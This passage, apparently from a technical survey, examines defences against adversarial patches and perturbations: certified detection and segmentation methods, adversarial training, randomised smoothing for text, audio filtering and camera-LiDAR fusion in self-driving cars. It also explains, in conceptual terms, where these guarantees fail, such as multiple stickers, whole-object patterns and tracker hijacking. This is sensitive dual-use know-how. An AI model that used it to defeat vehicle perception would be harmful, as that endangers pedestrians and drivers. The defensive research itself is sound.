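An object is certified under the assumption that the attacker erases all evidence of it from the windows affected by a patch of a given size. If the remaining windows still indicate an object, no patch of that size can hide it from the second network. When that network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. For a certified object, the system is therefore guaranteed either to find at least part of it or to raise the alarm.

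Running the two networks in parallel on separate processors keeps the added delay small. But when the patch was on the object itself, Xiang and Mittal could certify only 7.5% of objects in everyday photographs and 2.1% in driving scenes.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) returned to masking and aimed to find the object instead of raising an alarm. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, masking one side of the picture and then the other. If a line misses the patch, one of the two masked pictures doesn't contain the patch, so the defence requires no information about the patch's shape, size or position. With 30 lines in each direction, the setting Zheng and colleagues used, the detector runs 121 times, including once on the full picture.

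One object may now produce dozens of boxes. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked copy if more than a share τ of it lies inside a box of the same class from the full picture. It groups the boxes that remain and merges each group into one. An attacker might exploit this step by creating a false box that causes the system to discard a good one, so the proof has to allow for that. It certifies an object if some copy without the patch produces a box b for which

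(τ·|b| − |b outside the object|) / |object| > T

where |·| means area and T is the share of the object that the final box must cover. Suppose the object covers 10,000 pixels, b covers 7,000 of them and nothing else, and τ is 0.6. The left side is then 0.42. If the system keeps b, the final box covers at least 70% of the object. If another box causes it to discard b, that box must contain over 60% of b, which is more than 4,200 pixels of the object. Either way, the output includes a box of the right class over more than 42% of the object, though the box could be much too large.

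Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker certifies two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, with a loss of about 1% in performance on clean images. When Zheng and colleagues tested the defences on YOLOv3 against one strong patch attack, average precision was 87.4% with NutNet, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 68.5% with DetectorGuard. NutNet's advantage applies to attackers who ignore the defence, whereas the two certified defences protect some objects from every attacker within their assumptions. Both guarantees cover only hiding attacks, not appearing attacks, which may be more dangerous for a car that remembers the signs it has seen.

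### Guarantees for segmentation

A detector can ignore a masked area, but a segmentation model has to label every pixel, including the hidden ones. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues introduced demasked smoothing. The method fills each masked area using an inpainting model, which predicts the missing content from its surroundings, and then segments each repaired copy.

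One version masks a different strip in each copy, as in the example above, and raises an alarm if a pixel's label in any copy differs from its label in the original picture. The other version corrects labels by majority vote. It divides the picture into columns as wide as the patch and shows each column in only one of five copies. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two copies. If a pixel has the same label in all five copies of the clean picture, it keeps that label in at least three after the attack, which is a majority.

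Each copy in the second version shows only about a fifth of the real picture, which greatly reduces accuracy. The table compares these results with DetectorGuard's:

| Defence | Largest patch, share of picture | Certified | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, everyday photographs | 0.6% | 7.5% of objects with the patch on them, 24.6% with it far away | Average precision falls from 92.9% to 92.4%; false alarms in 4.0% of pictures |
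| DetectorGuard, driving pictures | 0.6% | 2.1% and 30.6% | Average precision falls from 93.1% to 92.4%; false alarms in 1.7% of pictures |
| Demasked smoothing, alarm | 1% | 63.6% of pixels | False alarms for 20.0% of correctly labelled pixels |
| Demasked smoothing, vote | 0.5% | 46.2% of pixels | mIoU falls from 0.53 to 0.25 |

Large areas such as sky and road are the easiest to certify, which inflates the pixel figures. When every class counts equally, the alarm version certifies 32.6% of a class's pixels on average and the voting version 13.0%. The defence therefore probably protects small objects, such as distant pedestrians, less well than the image as a whole.

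Computing time is another obstacle. Certifying 2,000 pictures on five graphics processors took 1.2 hours for the voting version and 2 hours for the alarm version, or about 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per picture. A car at 30 km/h travels about 18 metres in the time the voting version takes to certify one picture.

### Attacks outside the assumptions

All these guarantees hold only if at least one view excludes the attacker's pixels and still shows enough of the object. A printed shirt covers most of the torso, so masking it hides most of the person, and masking the paint on a fully painted car hides the car. ObjectSeeker's assumptions explicitly rule out a patch that covers the whole object. A sticker on the lens may affect so much of the image that no useful mask can exclude it.

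Defending against several patches at once also takes more computation, and Eykholt and colleagues had already used two stickers on a stop sign in 2018. If 30 masks are enough for one patch, covering every possible pair of patches with two masks takes another 435 combinations. Zheng and colleagues found that the computation ObjectSeeker needs rises exponentially with the number of patches.

Even a single poster can exceed a guarantee's fixed size limit as a car approaches it. A poster that fills 1% of the camera image at 20 metres fills about 4% at 10 metres, so a guarantee for patches of up to 1% no longer applies.

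Researchers are still extending the method. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for certification but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the alarm guarantee to some pictures that a classifier gets wrong or whose masked copies receive different predictions. *MRCert* (2026) is intended to certify, in deployed systems, pictures that already contain a patch, which would address the evaluation-only limit described in *PatchDEMUX*.

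### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Instead of minimising the loss on clean inputs, the developer looks for the weights w that

minimise E<sub>x</sub>[max<sub>δ</sub> L(f<sub>w</sub>(x + δ), y)]

Each step of adversarial training finds a perturbation δ that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input. The attack has to run at every step because a perturbation that worked against the earlier weights may not work against the updated ones.

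Adversarial training of detectors takes a lot of computation and has not worked well against patches. Liu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN for ten passes through the data, each taking about 32 hours on ten GPUs. This raised mAP under attack by only 4.2 percentage points and lowered it on clean pictures by 8.8. On their photographs of printed patches, the trained detector was slightly easier to fool than the undefended one. *IPG* (2025) points out that generating a new patch at every training step is impractical because a patch can occupy a vast number of positions relative to the objects in a picture.

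Adversarial training made a large difference to SAC's patch-segmentation network. The network separates only two classes, patch and background, and needs no hand-labelled training data because software inserts each patch at a recorded position. Segmenting whole street scenes is harder. Optimising a single patch could take Nesti and colleagues hours, so repeating a full search throughout training would be impractical, and developers would have to use weaker attacks.

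Training language models on attacks also takes a lot of computation. At the rate TextFooler needed for long film reviews, attacking 10,000 reviews once each would take more than 11 million queries. A model trained on a narrow attack can also learn to handle only that attack, as when Jia and Liang's model apparently learned just to ignore the last sentence.

### Guarantees against changed words

Randomised smoothing applies the masking argument to text. The defender makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words at random in each one, classifies the copies and takes the most common answer. A changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible. If the text has n words, each copy shows k of them and the attacker changes r, the share of copies that contain a changed word is

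q = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The attacker can lower the winning answer's share of the votes by at most q and raise another's by at most q. The result is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2q.

Suppose each copy of a 20-word text shows only two of the words. If the attacker changes one word, the share of copies that show it, q, is 0.10. A classification that wins by 65% to 35% is then safe, because its lead of 0.30 exceeds twice q, or 0.20. If the attacker changes two words, q rises to about 0.19 and the guarantee fails, because twice q now exceeds the lead. In practice, the defender estimates the vote shares from a random sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

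Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the classifier with less information. Another version replaces each word with a random synonym. If "film" and "movie" are in the same synonym set, the defender replaces either one with a random member of that set, so an attacker gains nothing by swapping them. This protects only against substitutions that the defender has listed.

Character recognition errors also count as changed words. If Tesseract misreads "increase" as "decrease", a guarantee for one arbitrary substitution covers the mistake. But it also applies when the author actually wrote "decrease", so the guaranteed answer may be wrong if the correct label depends on that word. Morris and colleagues identified the same problem in the attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover an added sentence. Voting over a few labels is also hard to extend to a model that writes free text or plans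 a robot's movements.

### Filtering sound

A speech recogniser can compress, filter or resample a recording before transcribing it, which may destroy a fragile perturbation. MP3 compression discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear, and Qin and colleagues hid their changes among those sounds. An attacker who expects compression can make the perturbation survive it, as Carlini and Wagner did, but this makes the perturbation louder.

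Filtering is even less promising against sound prepared for a loudspeaker. Yakura and Sakuma had already confined their perturbation to a frequency range that speech also uses, so a filter that removed it would also remove much of what the recogniser needs. Filtering offers no protection against an attacker who plays a clear spoken instruction.

### Other sensors and earlier frames

A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera-based detector leaves the person's outline largely intact in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. LiDAR could also show that a manhole cover is flat when the camera's segmentation model labels it as a wall. It helps much less with signs, because their meaning is in their colours and lettering.

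The benefit of using both a camera and LiDAR depends on how the car combines their detections. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera 60% of the time and from the LiDAR 10% of the time, independently. If the car stops when either sensor detects someone, the attack succeeds 6% of the time. If the car stops only when both detect someone, it succeeds 64% of the time. However, the first rule makes it easier to stop the car with a false object, because fooling one sensor is enough.

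An attacker can also target the second sensor. The Munich researchers' tape attack works on a LiDAR as well as a camera. Both sensors respond to an object's shape, so an attacker could also try to 3D-print an object with a shape optimised against both at once.

Comparing frames over time removes brief errors, but Eykholt and colleagues' signs fooled YOLO v2 in most frames, enough to defeat the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed. Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking exploited the comparison between frames to mislead the car, and sometimes needed to fool the detector in only one frame.
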